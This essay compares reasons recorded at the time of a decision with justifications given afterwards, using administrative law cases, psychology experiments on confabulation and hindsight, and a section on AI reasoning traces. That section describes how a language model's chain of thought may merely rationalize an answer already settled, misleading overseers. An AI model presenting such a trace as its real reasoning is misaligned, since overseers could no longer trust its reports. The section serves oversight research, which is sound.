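# Reasons recorded at the time of decision versus justifications given afterwards, and what this means for overseeing AI

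## Reasons given at the time and reasons given afterwards

Many institutions require people who make decisions on behalf of others to write down why. Courts, auditors, scientific journals and hospitals all give more weight to reasons recorded when the decision was made (contemporaneous reasons) than to reasons first offered later (post hoc justification). They do so because a person who writes after the result is known, or after a complaint has arrived, knows what the reasons need to support. The same issue now arises for AI systems, many of which write long passages of apparent reasoning before they answer and will also explain themselves afterwards if a user asks. How much an overseer can learn from either text depends partly on what "the reason" for a decision means, and it can mean several things, as the example of a refused benefit claim shows.

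### One refusal, three accounts

An administrative law judge, an official of the Social Security Administration, denied Daniel Walls's claim for US disability benefits. One of Walls's doctors, Dr. Novotney, had written that severe obesity and nerve pain kept Walls from standing for long, or from sitting for more than half an hour without numbness. The judge gave three written reasons for discounting this opinion: that Novotney had contradicted his own earlier statements, that Walls had shown signs of malingering, and that the opinion did not fit the treatment notes.

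In *Walls v. Bisignano* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found no contradiction. The administrative law judge had attributed Dr. Geffen's opinion to Novotney. The same mix-up affected his suspicion that Walls was malingering. He thought Walls brought a cane only to doctors whose support he wanted for his claim, but Walls had no cane when he saw Novotney, and nothing showed that he had ever asked Geffen for a statement. The court sent the claim back for reconsideration.

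The judge's written statement is real, but the next two documents are hypothetical. The first is a note he scribbled while reading the file: "Novotney has changed his story. Cane?" The second is a defense that an agency lawyer wrote after Walls complained, arguing that the mix-up was harmless because Geffen's assessment was more persuasive. The lawyer would have a point, since the Ninth Circuit accepted that a judge may prefer Geffen's assessment to Novotney's. But the court would not uphold the refusal on that ground, because this judge had never considered it.

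### Cause, ground and justification

Each of the three papers gives a reason for the refusal, but the reasons do not all answer the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favor an action from reasons for which a person acts, and both from reasons that merely explain what the person did. In its example, a Chancellor taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in its favor. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is not a reason for her, as Chancellor, to introduce it, though the tax may still be a good one.

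An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses Othello to show that the reason that explains an action can differ from the reasons that motivate or justify it. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. In his own mind, he is acting because of her infidelity, which never happened. The fact that he believed she was unfaithful explains the killing, but nothing justifies it.

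The same distinctions apply to the refusal in Walls's case. It was caused partly by a misreading, because the judge attributed one doctor's words to another. The judge relied on the consideration that Novotney had contradicted himself. He could not have relied on the misreading itself, because it would have stopped influencing him if he had noticed it. The result might be justified by the fact that Geffen's assessment was better supported, but the judge never weighed that.

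A consideration can justify an act, even an admirable one, without the person having thought of it at the time. Captain Sullenberger landed an Airbus that had lost all engine thrust, and everyone survived. He said afterwards that he had not been thinking about the potential loss of life and suggested that doing so would have distracted him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this example from the philosopher Julia Markovits. The danger to the passengers was an excellent reason for what he did, but a report that listed it among the thoughts guiding him would be false.

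Lawyers tend to treat these senses as one. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) distinguishes explaining a decision, which means identifying the main factors that led to it, from justifying it, which means showing that it was right and just. It then groups both under "reason-giving", as lawyers do. This is harmless when the decider's actual reasons are also good ones, but it causes trouble when somebody rationalizes, which means presenting good reasons for a decision as the ones that produced it when they did not.

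Causes are the hardest of the three to get from a document, because many of them are invisible to the person they act on. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) mentions in passing that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards, a finding that goes back to psychological experiments of the 1970s. The paper's own standard is causal, in that an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the output. One way to test this is to ask whether changing a factor would have changed the decision. Nothing the judge wrote can settle whether he would have refused Walls if he had kept the two doctors apart. The nearest thing to an experiment is to decide the claim again with the error corrected, which is roughly what sending it back achieves.

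### Late and true, early and false

Small changes to Walls's case show that when a reason was given does not settle whether it is true. If the judge had compared the two doctors, preferred Geffen, and then carelessly drafted a decision that mentioned only the supposed contradiction, the lawyer's later defense would be true. If instead he had taken a dislike to Walls at the hearing, made up his mind, and then searched the file for something to write, his statement would be a rationalization even though he recorded it at the time. So would his private note, if he wrote it after making up his mind.

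A stated reason can also be wrong about the world without being wrong about what the decider thought. The judge's actual statement was wrong about the doctors, but as far as anyone knows, it accurately reflected the judge's belief that Novotney had contradicted himself. The mistake was exposed by the record's fidelity, meaning its accuracy about the decision. Someone writing with knowledge of the coming objections would have cited Geffen correctly and hidden the confusion.

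The reason recorded at the time of a decision can be false and the one given afterwards true, as may have happened in *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, an English case of 1995. A council's decision letter refused housing to an applicant from Greece on the ground that the applicant had become homeless intentionally. After the applicant went to court, the council filed evidence that its real reason was that accommodation was available in Greece. The first judge accepted this, but the Court of Appeal reversed him, as Lord Justice Jackson (2013) recounts in *Lanner Parish Council, R (on the application of) v The Cornwall Council*. The Court of Appeal did not need to find the new reason untrue. If the council's evidence was right, its decision letter had given a false reason.

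In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the only reason the Secretary of Commerce had given for adding a citizenship question to the census "seems to have been contrived". The Secretary said at the time of his decision that the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But he had begun working toward the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that voting rights had anything to do with it. His policy director saw his own task as to "find the best rationale", and Commerce officials looked for an agency that would make the request. Justice Thomas, dissenting on this point, called the evidence thin and warned that such inquiries could turn judicial review into an endless dispute over motives.

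Much of the evidence that discredited the Secretary's explanation was also recorded at the time, in more than 12,000 pages of internal material from before he announced the decision. Documents from the time of a decision can therefore differ quite a lot in value. A working note and a public statement may both predate any lawsuit, but the person writing the statement already has readers to satisfy.

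American courts often call any late reason a "post hoc rationalization". In *Howard v. Colvin* (2015), the Ninth Circuit used the phrase for reasons that a benefits judge "could have given" for rejecting a doctor's opinion, when he had not mentioned the doctor. Judge Tashima used it in *Bray v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* (2009), where a lower court had filled a gap by inferring what a benefits judge must have assumed about a claimant's computer skills. Neither use depended on anyone being dishonest. The phrase implies both that a reason came late and that it did not produce the conclusion, but a date can prove only that it came late.

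### Five questions

If a date does not settle whether a reason is true, a regime that relies on dates also needs rules on what the decider must record and by when, what anyone may add later, who checks, and what follows a failure. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a similar model of accountability, in which an actor gives an account to a forum that can impose consequences. Rules on deadlines and later additions go beyond that model, and they are what separate reasons recorded at the time from reasons given afterwards. On what to record, the paper warns that incomplete records can make a problem appear to lie in the wrong place, while indiscriminate recording can bury the useful part.

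For a claim like Walls's, the judge must put the grounds in the written decision when issuing it. A court checks those grounds and allows little to be added to them. Under the leading judgment in *Ermakov*, it would generally admit later evidence for "elucidation not fundamental alteration", such as to correct a transcription error. The UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) explains the suspicion of later accounts, which may amount to no more than "this is what I wished had been said".

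After a decision fails, the decision-maker often just makes a new one, which may have the same outcome. In *Lanner*, a council misread a policy that allowed about 12 homes when it stated its reasons for permitting 25. By the time Lord Justice Jackson held that the permission had been open to challenge, the council had approved the same 25 homes again on a correct reading of the policy, and the objectors lost their appeal.

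Four regimes repay comparison on these questions:

- Administrative law, because its courts have had to rule on what happens when an official's later reasons differ from the stated ones.
- Accounting, because some choices about how to treat a transaction become easy to manipulate once the company knows which treatment produces the better profit.
- Preregistration, in which researchers file their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results, because it fixes a prediction at a date that outsiders can verify.
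- Clinical documentation, because doctors and nurses write their notes in the middle of the work, mainly for the patient's care, and other people later use those notes as evidence.

### What a language model writes before it answers

In March 2026, Nevada's employment agency was rolling out a $2.6 million Google-run AI tool for unemployment benefit appeals, according to the Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). The tool reviews the hearing material, checks state law and issues a ruling that a human referee must approve, The Nevada Independent reported. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents, but the agency said it had fixed these faults. A claimant who loses can ask for the reason in any of the three senses, and the referee may be able to give only part of the answer.

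Language models raise the question most sharply. A language model is a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers developers set by training it on text. Given all the tokens so far, which are words or pieces of words, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "Walls cannot sit for more than thirty", the token "minutes" would get a high probability and "doctors" a very low one. Software produces all of the model's writing by picking a token, often by a weighted random draw, adding it to the end of the text, and running the model again on the longer text.

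Earlier chatbots usually went straight to an answer. Reasoning models first write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and developers train them to do this because it improves results on hard problems. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, which summarizes an international expert assessment, describes such models as generating and comparing several outcomes before selecting a final answer. Given Walls's file, a model might list the medical opinions, note that two doctors disagree, recheck who wrote what, and then recommend a decision.

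From the file and the instructions (*x*), the model produces a trace (*r*) with probability *p*(*r* | *x*), and then an answer (*a*) with probability *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*). This order makes the trace an input to the answer, but the trace may not affect it. If *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*) stays nearly the same whatever *r* contains, the model would have refused the claim anyway. If the probability changes a great deal with *r*, the trace affected the answer, though not necessarily in the way its sentences describe.

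A model's reasoning trace resembles a record made at the time of decision. It exists before the answer does and before anyone has complained, so in its timing it corresponds to the judge's scribbled note. It often reads like deliberation, with false starts and corrections. It may also share a function with human reason-giving. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that a duty to give reasons works largely by making human deciders take more care, since they know reasons must follow, and that explanations generated for a machine's users have no such effect. Their argument fits reasoning traces less neatly than it fits those explanations, because a trace comes early enough to change the answer.

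A model writes its own trace, whereas an audit trail is a time-stamped log kept by a system that the program under review cannot edit. The trace also leaves out the computation behind each token. That computation could already overwhelmingly favor refusal when the trace begins, and the trace would then be a plausible argument for an outcome that was already settled. Researchers' tests for this include altering traces and planting hints in questions.

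If Walls asked such a model afterwards why it had refused him, the same loop would generate a new passage, with the refusal now part of the text it continues. That explanation would be like the lawyer's defense, because both come after the decision. It is an open question whether the trace should be treated like the judge's note, and even the note was useful only if the judge could still have changed his mind when he wrote it.

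## Why a reason found afterwards tells a reviewer less

The agency lawyer in the hypothetical version of Walls's case had more time than the judge to look for the best argument. Even if a court can find nothing wrong with the lawyer's defense of the refusal, it learns less from it than it would from the same argument in the judge's own decision, because it cannot tell how many weaker arguments the lawyer tried and dropped.

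### The best of ten reasons

A decision is sound if it was right on the evidence available when the judge made it. Review is fallible, so suppose, for illustration, that a stated reason survives it with probability 0.8 if the decision was sound and 0.2 if it was not. If a court starts at even odds and the judge's one reason survives, the court should raise its belief that the decision was sound to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%.

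The lawyer can instead test ten reasons in private and file one that will survive review, if there is one. When the decision is unsound, each reason fails with probability 0.8, and all ten fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. An unsound decision therefore survives review with probability of about 0.89, while a sound one survives almost every time. A surviving reason now raises the court's belief that the decision is sound to only 1 / (1 + 0.89), or about 53%.

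| Reasons the defender can try | Sound decision survives | Unsound decision survives | Belief in soundness after survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 73% |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 89% | 53% |

The 53% is an upper limit, because it assumes that lawyers search just as hard for a reason when the decision is sound. If they only repeat the judge's original reason for sound decisions, a sound decision survives 80% of the time and an unsound one 89%. Survival is then slight evidence against the decision, and belief that it is sound falls to 47%.

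A single surviving reason multiplies the odds of soundness by 4, and the best of ten multiplies them by about 1.12, whatever odds the court started from. A court that was already 90% confident would end at 97% after the single reason and 91% after the best of ten.

Hiding the failures matters much more. Suppose the lawyer had to try reasons one after another in front of the court, stopping at the first that survived. One failure followed by one survival would leave the court at exactly 50%, since 0.2 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.2, and two failures followed by a survival would lower that to 20%. A court that sees every attempt can allow for the search. Readers of a scientific study can't do this if the scientists measured many outcomes and reported only the one that worked. Recording reasons early does not help if the judge lists ten grounds in the original decision and the court asks only whether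 any one of them holds up.

Stricter review also limits the harm from repeated attempts to find a reason. If only 2% of the reasons for unsound decisions survived review, ten attempts would get about 18% of those decisions through, and a reviewer could still be about 85% confident that a decision whose reason survived was sound.

The calculation also assumes that the ten reasons are independent, meaning that once we know whether the decision was sound, one reason's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. Real reasons often share a weakness, as two of the judge's did when he confused Walls's doctors. If the ten reasons either all hold up or all fail, ten attempts are equivalent to one, and belief that the decision was sound returns to 80%. If that happens in half of all cases and the reasons are independent in the other half, at least one reason holds up for about 55% of unsound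 decisions and 90% of sound ones, and belief comes to about 62%. Reasons can also compensate for each other's failures: if five arguments each worked in a different fifth of unsound cases, the lawyer would have one that worked in every unsound case.

### Searching before writing

This arithmetic doesn't depend on when the reason was found. A judge who rationalizes before signing his decision can also run through ten possible grounds. If he can foresee which one will survive, the same 53% applies to his decision as to the lawyer's defense. The search for a rationale in the census case came close to this.

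Such a search is less productive at the time of decision, because the judge has to guess which doctor's opinion will be disputed, while the lawyer has read the complaint and knows. If the judge's guesses are no better than chance, picking one ground out of ten gains him nothing. The ground he picks survives 20% of the time when the decision is unsound, and the court can go back to 80%. How much a court should trust a reason recorded at the time therefore depends partly on how well the decider could predict the review.

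### Reasons people sincerely give

Lawyers look for arguments on purpose. A judge may instead be trying honestly to recall why he refused a claim, but he may never have known the reason.

The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Posing as consumer researchers, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When asked directly, virtually everyone denied that position had any effect.

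In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized word pairs and later named the first example of a category that came to mind. Learning "ocean-moon" made students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

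Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly have caused their response, much as an outsider would. An experiment with a passage from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* supports this fairly directly. The researchers cut a description of a baby's messy crib from some copies, which made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the text. Of those who had read the description, 86% said it had added to the effect. Readers whose copies lacked it predicted nearly the same thing, so having read it seems to have added little to the reports. On this theory, people should still report accurately when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible. A benefits judge should therefore often be able to report the influence of a doctor's clear opinion, but not that of a document's position in the file.

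There are good reasons to interpret these findings cautiously. The authors admitted that they had chosen situations largely because they expected people to be wrong, though they added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Critics objected that they never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptical readings of the stocking study are mistaken about what introspection should be expected to reveal. A shopper's ground for choosing, meaning the consideration she relied on, can differ from the cause of her choice. If she said that the right-hand pair felt softer, she may have described her ground accurately even if the pair's position made it seem softer and her answer didn't reveal that cause.

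The stocking study also reveals an error only across the group, since no one can tell which shoppers were swayed by position. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect such errors in individuals. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, and immediately asked why they had chosen it.

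Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when swaps they reported in a later interview are included. When they missed a swap, participants mostly went on to defend a choice they had not made, an effect the researchers called choice blindness. Some praised features that only the substituted face had, which cannot have been why they chose the other one. A few gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, such as a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn. Many remarks were too general to assign to either face.

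The comparison with ordinary trials is more worrying for a reviewer. Three raters who did not know which trials involved a swap scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones. The two sets did not differ in length either. If this holds for more serious decisions, a reviewer cannot pick out an invented reason by its vagueness or lack of confidence.

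The effect also appears outside choices between strangers' faces, which are trivial and may leave little memory of the reasons behind them. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) let shoppers choose between two jams or two teas and then secretly switched the containers. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* applies the method to investments and pensions, and summarizes earlier work as showing that many people miss the change even when researchers account for attention and engagement. None of these choices resembles a reasoned ruling on a medical file, where the decider has usually had to work through the considerations one at a time.

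Choice blindness also shows that a reason given soon after a decision can still come too late. Participants explained their choices within seconds, but they were already holding the wrong photograph. If they had written down "blonde, smiling" before the experimenter handed them a picture, the note would have exposed the swap. An official can likewise end up defending a decision he didn't make, because someone has since mislabeled the file or because he misremembers what he decided.

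### Knowing how it turned out

Reasons given afterwards often come from someone who also knows the result. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) tested how knowing the result affects judgment. Students read a short account of an obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying what had really happened. Each group was told a different outcome, so for three of them the sentence was false.

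In all 24 comparisons, people who were told an outcome rated it more likely than people who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. For example, students who knew of no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, and those who believed it had happened gave it 57%. Most people in the informed groups still thought that other outcomes had been possible, but they saw the past as more predictable than it had been.

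The outcome also changed which facts looked like reasons. One fact in the account was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its importance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11 and those given no outcome rated it 4.28. People can therefore select reasons to fit a result even when, like these students, they have nothing to defend.

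Asking people to set the outcome aside did little. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and their estimates for the announced outcome were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Students in the third experiment who knew an outcome also gave more reasons for their estimates. Fischhoff suggested that knowing what happened may help people know where to look for reasons and what to accept as one. This would increase the number of attempts in the earlier calculation.

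People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, if people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. The researchers could show this only because they had kept the original answers.

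*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replication attempts, lists one successful replication and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a substantial average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians under a preregistered plan and found no significant difference, though pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure is a 2024 work by Pinto whose summary closely matches theirs, so the two may well describe the same data.

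This uncertainty mainly concerns one experimental design. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found hindsight bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings, and links it to problems in clinical diagnosis, patent evaluation and legal judgment. It also reports that warning people about the bias does not discernibly reduce it, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might. If so, telling a reviewer to ignore the outcome is a weak safeguard, and recording what the decider knew at the time is more promising.

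Hindsight bias can accompany learning about the world. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to replicate work by Groß and colleagues (2023), who found that the bias appeared alongside better estimates of new objects of the same kind. People had learned something, and then could not set it aside when recalling what they used to think. The same can happen to an official who gives a reason late. The reason may be better than any available at the time, and so may mislead a reviewer about how the official decided.

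Reviewers also know how a decision turned out, which can bias their judgment of it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues gave 692 people descriptions of medical decisions and asked how good the decisions were. People rated the same decision more favorably when it had turned out well, as in the original 1988 study, which had only 20 participants. A record made beforehand cannot remove this bias, but it lets a second reviewer judge the decision without learning the result.

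### Expecting to be asked

The argument so far has been that reasons recorded at the time of a decision are better evidence. Whether requiring them also makes decision-makers more careful depends a good deal on when the requirement is imposed and who will receive the reasons.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. Some believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify them to a person who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Half wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and half afterwards. Raters scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, where 1 meant seeing only one side and 3 meant acknowledging at least two sides without connecting them.

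Among people who wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, those expecting a listener of unknown views averaged 2.05 for complexity, against 1.56 for the anonymous group. They seemed to be anticipating objections. Among people who had already committed themselves, expecting such a listener lowered the average from 1.64 to 1.39, because they were thinking of reasons why they were right. Commitment lowered complexity only when people also expected a listener, since the anonymous group's thoughts were about as complex after taking a position as before.

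These questions had no right answers, so they couldn't show whether complexity came with accuracy. *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) used questions that did have right answers. Participants saw how real people had answered half of a personality test and predicted their answers to the rest. Some learned before seeing any answers that they would have to justify their predictions, and others learned this only afterwards. Those who knew beforehand were more accurate and had a better sense of how far to trust their own judgment. Telling people that they must explain a decision can therefore come too late even before they decide, if they have already formed an impression.

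*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The kind that does, he said, is "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". People must expect to answer to someone they respect but whose views they do not know, and must feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

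Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, give examples of accountability both improving and harming judgment. It has made people pay more attention to evidence against their hypotheses and state more realistic probabilities. It has also made them more defensive, more willing to keep spending on failing projects, and more easily distracted by irrelevant details.

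*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. The most common finding is that accountable people take longer to decide, which suggests effort but doesn't guarantee a better result. Most of this work was done in laboratories, but Accountable Governance, a research group at Utrecht University, describes an experiment that included professional regulators. Accountability made their recall of information more accurate, and they did not give undue weight to what they had read last.

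Institutions can fairly easily impose the duty before the decision, but keeping the audience's views unknown is harder. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people who expected a liberal listener reported more liberal attitudes than the anonymous group, and those who expected a conservative listener reported more conservative ones. This happened only among people who wrote their thoughts first. Writing early gave them a chance to move toward the listener's opinion, and their notes then supported it.

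Officials, auditors and doctors usually know a lot about who will read their records. A benefits judge whose rulings the same court has sent back several times has learned which phrases it accepts. Tetlock and Mellers describe a related worry that when intelligence agencies assess analysts on their methods, the analysts may focus on looking rigorous to their superiors at the expense of understanding the world.

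## Administrative law: an agency is judged on the grounds it gave

When an American court reviews a federal agency's decision, it asks whether the grounds the agency gave at the time can support that decision. If they cannot, the decision normally fails, even if the agency's lawyers have since thought of a better ground. This is the *Chenery* rule, named after a 1940s dispute over utility shares. It would have defeated the lawyer who defended the refusal of Walls's claim, and it removes much of the advantage of a long private search for arguments. However, the judges who framed it mainly wanted to stop courts and lawyers from making decisions that Congress had given to an agency.

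### One order, two sets of grounds

Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve its reorganization plan. While its plans were pending, sixteen officers and directors bought about 7.5% of its preferred stock on the open market. The plan would have converted their purchases into more than 10% of the new company's common stock. Nobody accused them of fraud, but the SEC insisted that they give up the stock for what they had paid plus interest. It said that principles of equity established by the courts barred people in their position of trust from such trading.

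In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principle. The SEC might have had good reasons of its own, drawn from its experience with reorganizations, but it had not clearly relied on them, so the Court sent the case back.

In 1945 the SEC reached the same result on new grounds. It reasoned that managers who control a utility's accounts, dividends and reorganization can push its share price down while they are buying, and that it would be practically impossible to prove afterwards whether they had. When the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1947, the Court upheld the SEC and restated the rule for decisions that only an agency may make. A court must judge such a decision solely on the agency's own grounds, and cannot uphold it by substituting better ones. The agency must also state its grounds clearly enough that the court need not guess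 at them.

Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Frankfurter, who had written the 1943 opinion. Jackson pointed out that the order, the evidence and the legislation were unchanged and only the rationale was new. He thought this made judicial review "a hopeless formality". He also mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's long experience with a problem that the majority itself said the SEC had never faced.

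Jackson's complaint is fair if the rule is meant to discover why an agency acted. By 1945 the SEC had already decided once what should happen to the stock, so its second set of reasons may have been a rationalization. The majority did not need to know whether it was, because it was enough that the SEC itself had adopted the new reasons and would answer for them.

Judges also consider their readers when deciding what to put in writing. In a letter to Chief Justice Stone a few days before the first ruling, Frankfurter (1943) agreed that a general SEC rule against such trading would have created "a totally different situation". He preferred to convey this "by innuendo", because the SEC might take a plain statement as a hint to issue such a rule.

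### What the court may look at

In *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962), the Interstate Commerce Commission had licensed a new trucking company in Nebraska after a union boycott disrupted service there, but did not explain why it chose this over ordering the existing truckers to carry the freight. Its lawyers offered a reason in court, and the Supreme Court refused to accept it in place of one from the Commission.

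An agency's lawyers did not have the authority to make the decision they defend, though they may understand it very well, and their job is to win. The Federalist Society's *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery* (1999), a report of a debate among judges, academics and government lawyers, describes a less obvious danger. Judge Silberman of the federal appeals court in Washington said a judge could easily ask an agency's lawyer, in a friendly way, whether the agency means to argue a certain point. The lawyer says yes because he wants to win, and the judge's own idea becomes the agency's position.

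Statements from officials can raise the same problem. In 1969 the Secretary of Transportation gave final approval to a six-lane highway that would destroy 26 acres of Overton Park in Memphis and separate the zoo from the rest of it. The law allowed federal money for such a road only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, but the Secretary never said why he thought there was none. After local residents and conservation groups sued, the government filed sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), Justice Marshall called these statements post hoc rationalizations and told the lower court to review the full administrative record.

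An administrative record contains the material an agency had before it when it made a decision, such as applications, studies, public comments and hearing transcripts, along with any findings it made. The agency assembles the record itself, usually after someone has sued. The documents date from the decision or earlier, but the record lacks the independence of an audit trail because the agency under review selects what goes in.

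Because the Secretary had given no reasons, Marshall allowed the lower court either to question the officials who took part in the decision or to accept new findings from the Secretary, provided that it viewed them critically. In 1973 the Secretary reconsidered and declined to approve the route, and the highway was never built through the park.

In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Comptroller of the Currency had refused to license a new bank in South Carolina, explaining briefly that the area did not need one. An appeals court wanted a trial to examine the question afresh. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the Comptroller had stated a reason, even if a short one, and a court could test it against the existing file. If the file did not support the reason, the court should send the decision back to the Comptroller.

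A reason given at the time must also justify everything the agency did. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the federal car-safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Most manufacturers chose the seatbelts. The agency then concluded that the seatbelts would not protect people effectively, and abolished the entire requirement. That conclusion did not justify abandoning airbags, which the agency had earlier judged effective, and it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court held the decision arbitrary and would not let lawyers supply the missing reasoning.

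A remand sends a decision back to the officials authorized to make it. Courts usually cancel the decision when they remand it, but they sometimes leave it in force while the agency repairs its explanation. The officials may change their minds, but if they keep the decision, they must themselves give the reason they now rely on and take responsibility for it.

### Explaining an old decision or making a new one

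The fate of Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) depended for a time on whether the government had explained an old reason more fully or given a new one. The program postponed the deportation of about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children, and made them eligible for work permits and some benefits. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended it because the Attorney General had concluded that it was unlawful. A federal court in Washington found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide a fuller one.

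Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, replied in June 2018 that she "declined to disturb" Duke's decision. She wrote that DACA was unlawful, that there were serious doubts about its legality even if it was lawful, and that it was bad policy, partly because Congress should grant any relief to a whole class of immigrants. She considered each reason sufficient alone.

The Supreme Court held by five votes to four in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) that most of this came too late. The Court explained that after a remand, an agency can elaborate on its reasoning at the time of the original decision, but it cannot add new reasons unless it makes a new decision and follows the procedures for one. Nielsen had left Duke's decision in place, so she could only elaborate on the original reasoning.

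The Court compared Nielsen's reasons strictly with Duke's memo, which had relied on illegality alone. It treated Nielsen's second reason, doubtful legality, as new, even though it sounds like a weaker version of Duke's, because an agency that thinks a program may be unlawful can choose to do nothing, while one that thinks it is unlawful presumably has to act. Nielsen's policy reasons appeared nowhere in Duke's memo.

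Without Nielsen's memo, the case resembled the seatbelt case. The Attorney General had objected to the benefits, but Duke had also ended the protection from deportation without saying why. She also hadn't considered people who had enrolled in courses, bought homes or started businesses in reliance on the program. Excluding Nielsen's memo mattered a great deal because it did discuss these people.

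Chief Justice Roberts gave several purposes for the rule. Requiring a new decision lets the public respond to it when it is made. Ignoring late reasons gives people confidence that an agency's reasons are more than convenient positions for a lawsuit. It also spares courts and challengers from having to answer reasons that keep changing. Only the concern about convenient positions bears on whether a reason is true. That concern had some basis here, because Nielsen wrote nine months after Duke, when three courts had already identified what was wrong with Duke's explanation.

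Justice Kavanaugh dissented on this point. He thought the rule was meant to stop lawyers and judges from inventing grounds, and that the majority was wrong to apply it to Nielsen, who as Secretary had full authority to keep or abandon the policy. He found it odd to ignore a department head's official explanation and then send the case back so that the same department could explain itself. He accepted that a court might refuse later explanations when an agency has judged an individual's past conduct or rights, but he argued that a continuing policy should be judged by whether the agency now has a reasonable explanation for it.

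Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker", and that the Court had regularly applied the rule to general policies. Kavanaugh's argument about Nielsen's authority is stronger than Roberts's. His argument about timing is less convincing, because an official who wants a court to consider new reasons can make a new decision, and Nielsen had expressly chosen not to.

Delay can settle a matter when an election is near. Kavanaugh expected the ruling to cause only "some delay", and Walters (2020), in *Why Proceduralism Won't Save Us from Trump*, also doubted that a procedural rule could restrain a determined administration. The department restricted DACA in July 2020 while it reconsidered, but a judge ruled in November that the acting Secretary responsible had not held office lawfully. In January 2021 a new president ordered the department to preserve the program. Justice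 Alito had complained in his dissent that the courts were blocking a lawful choice for an entire presidential term without ever holding it unlawful.

### A reason given on time that was not the reason

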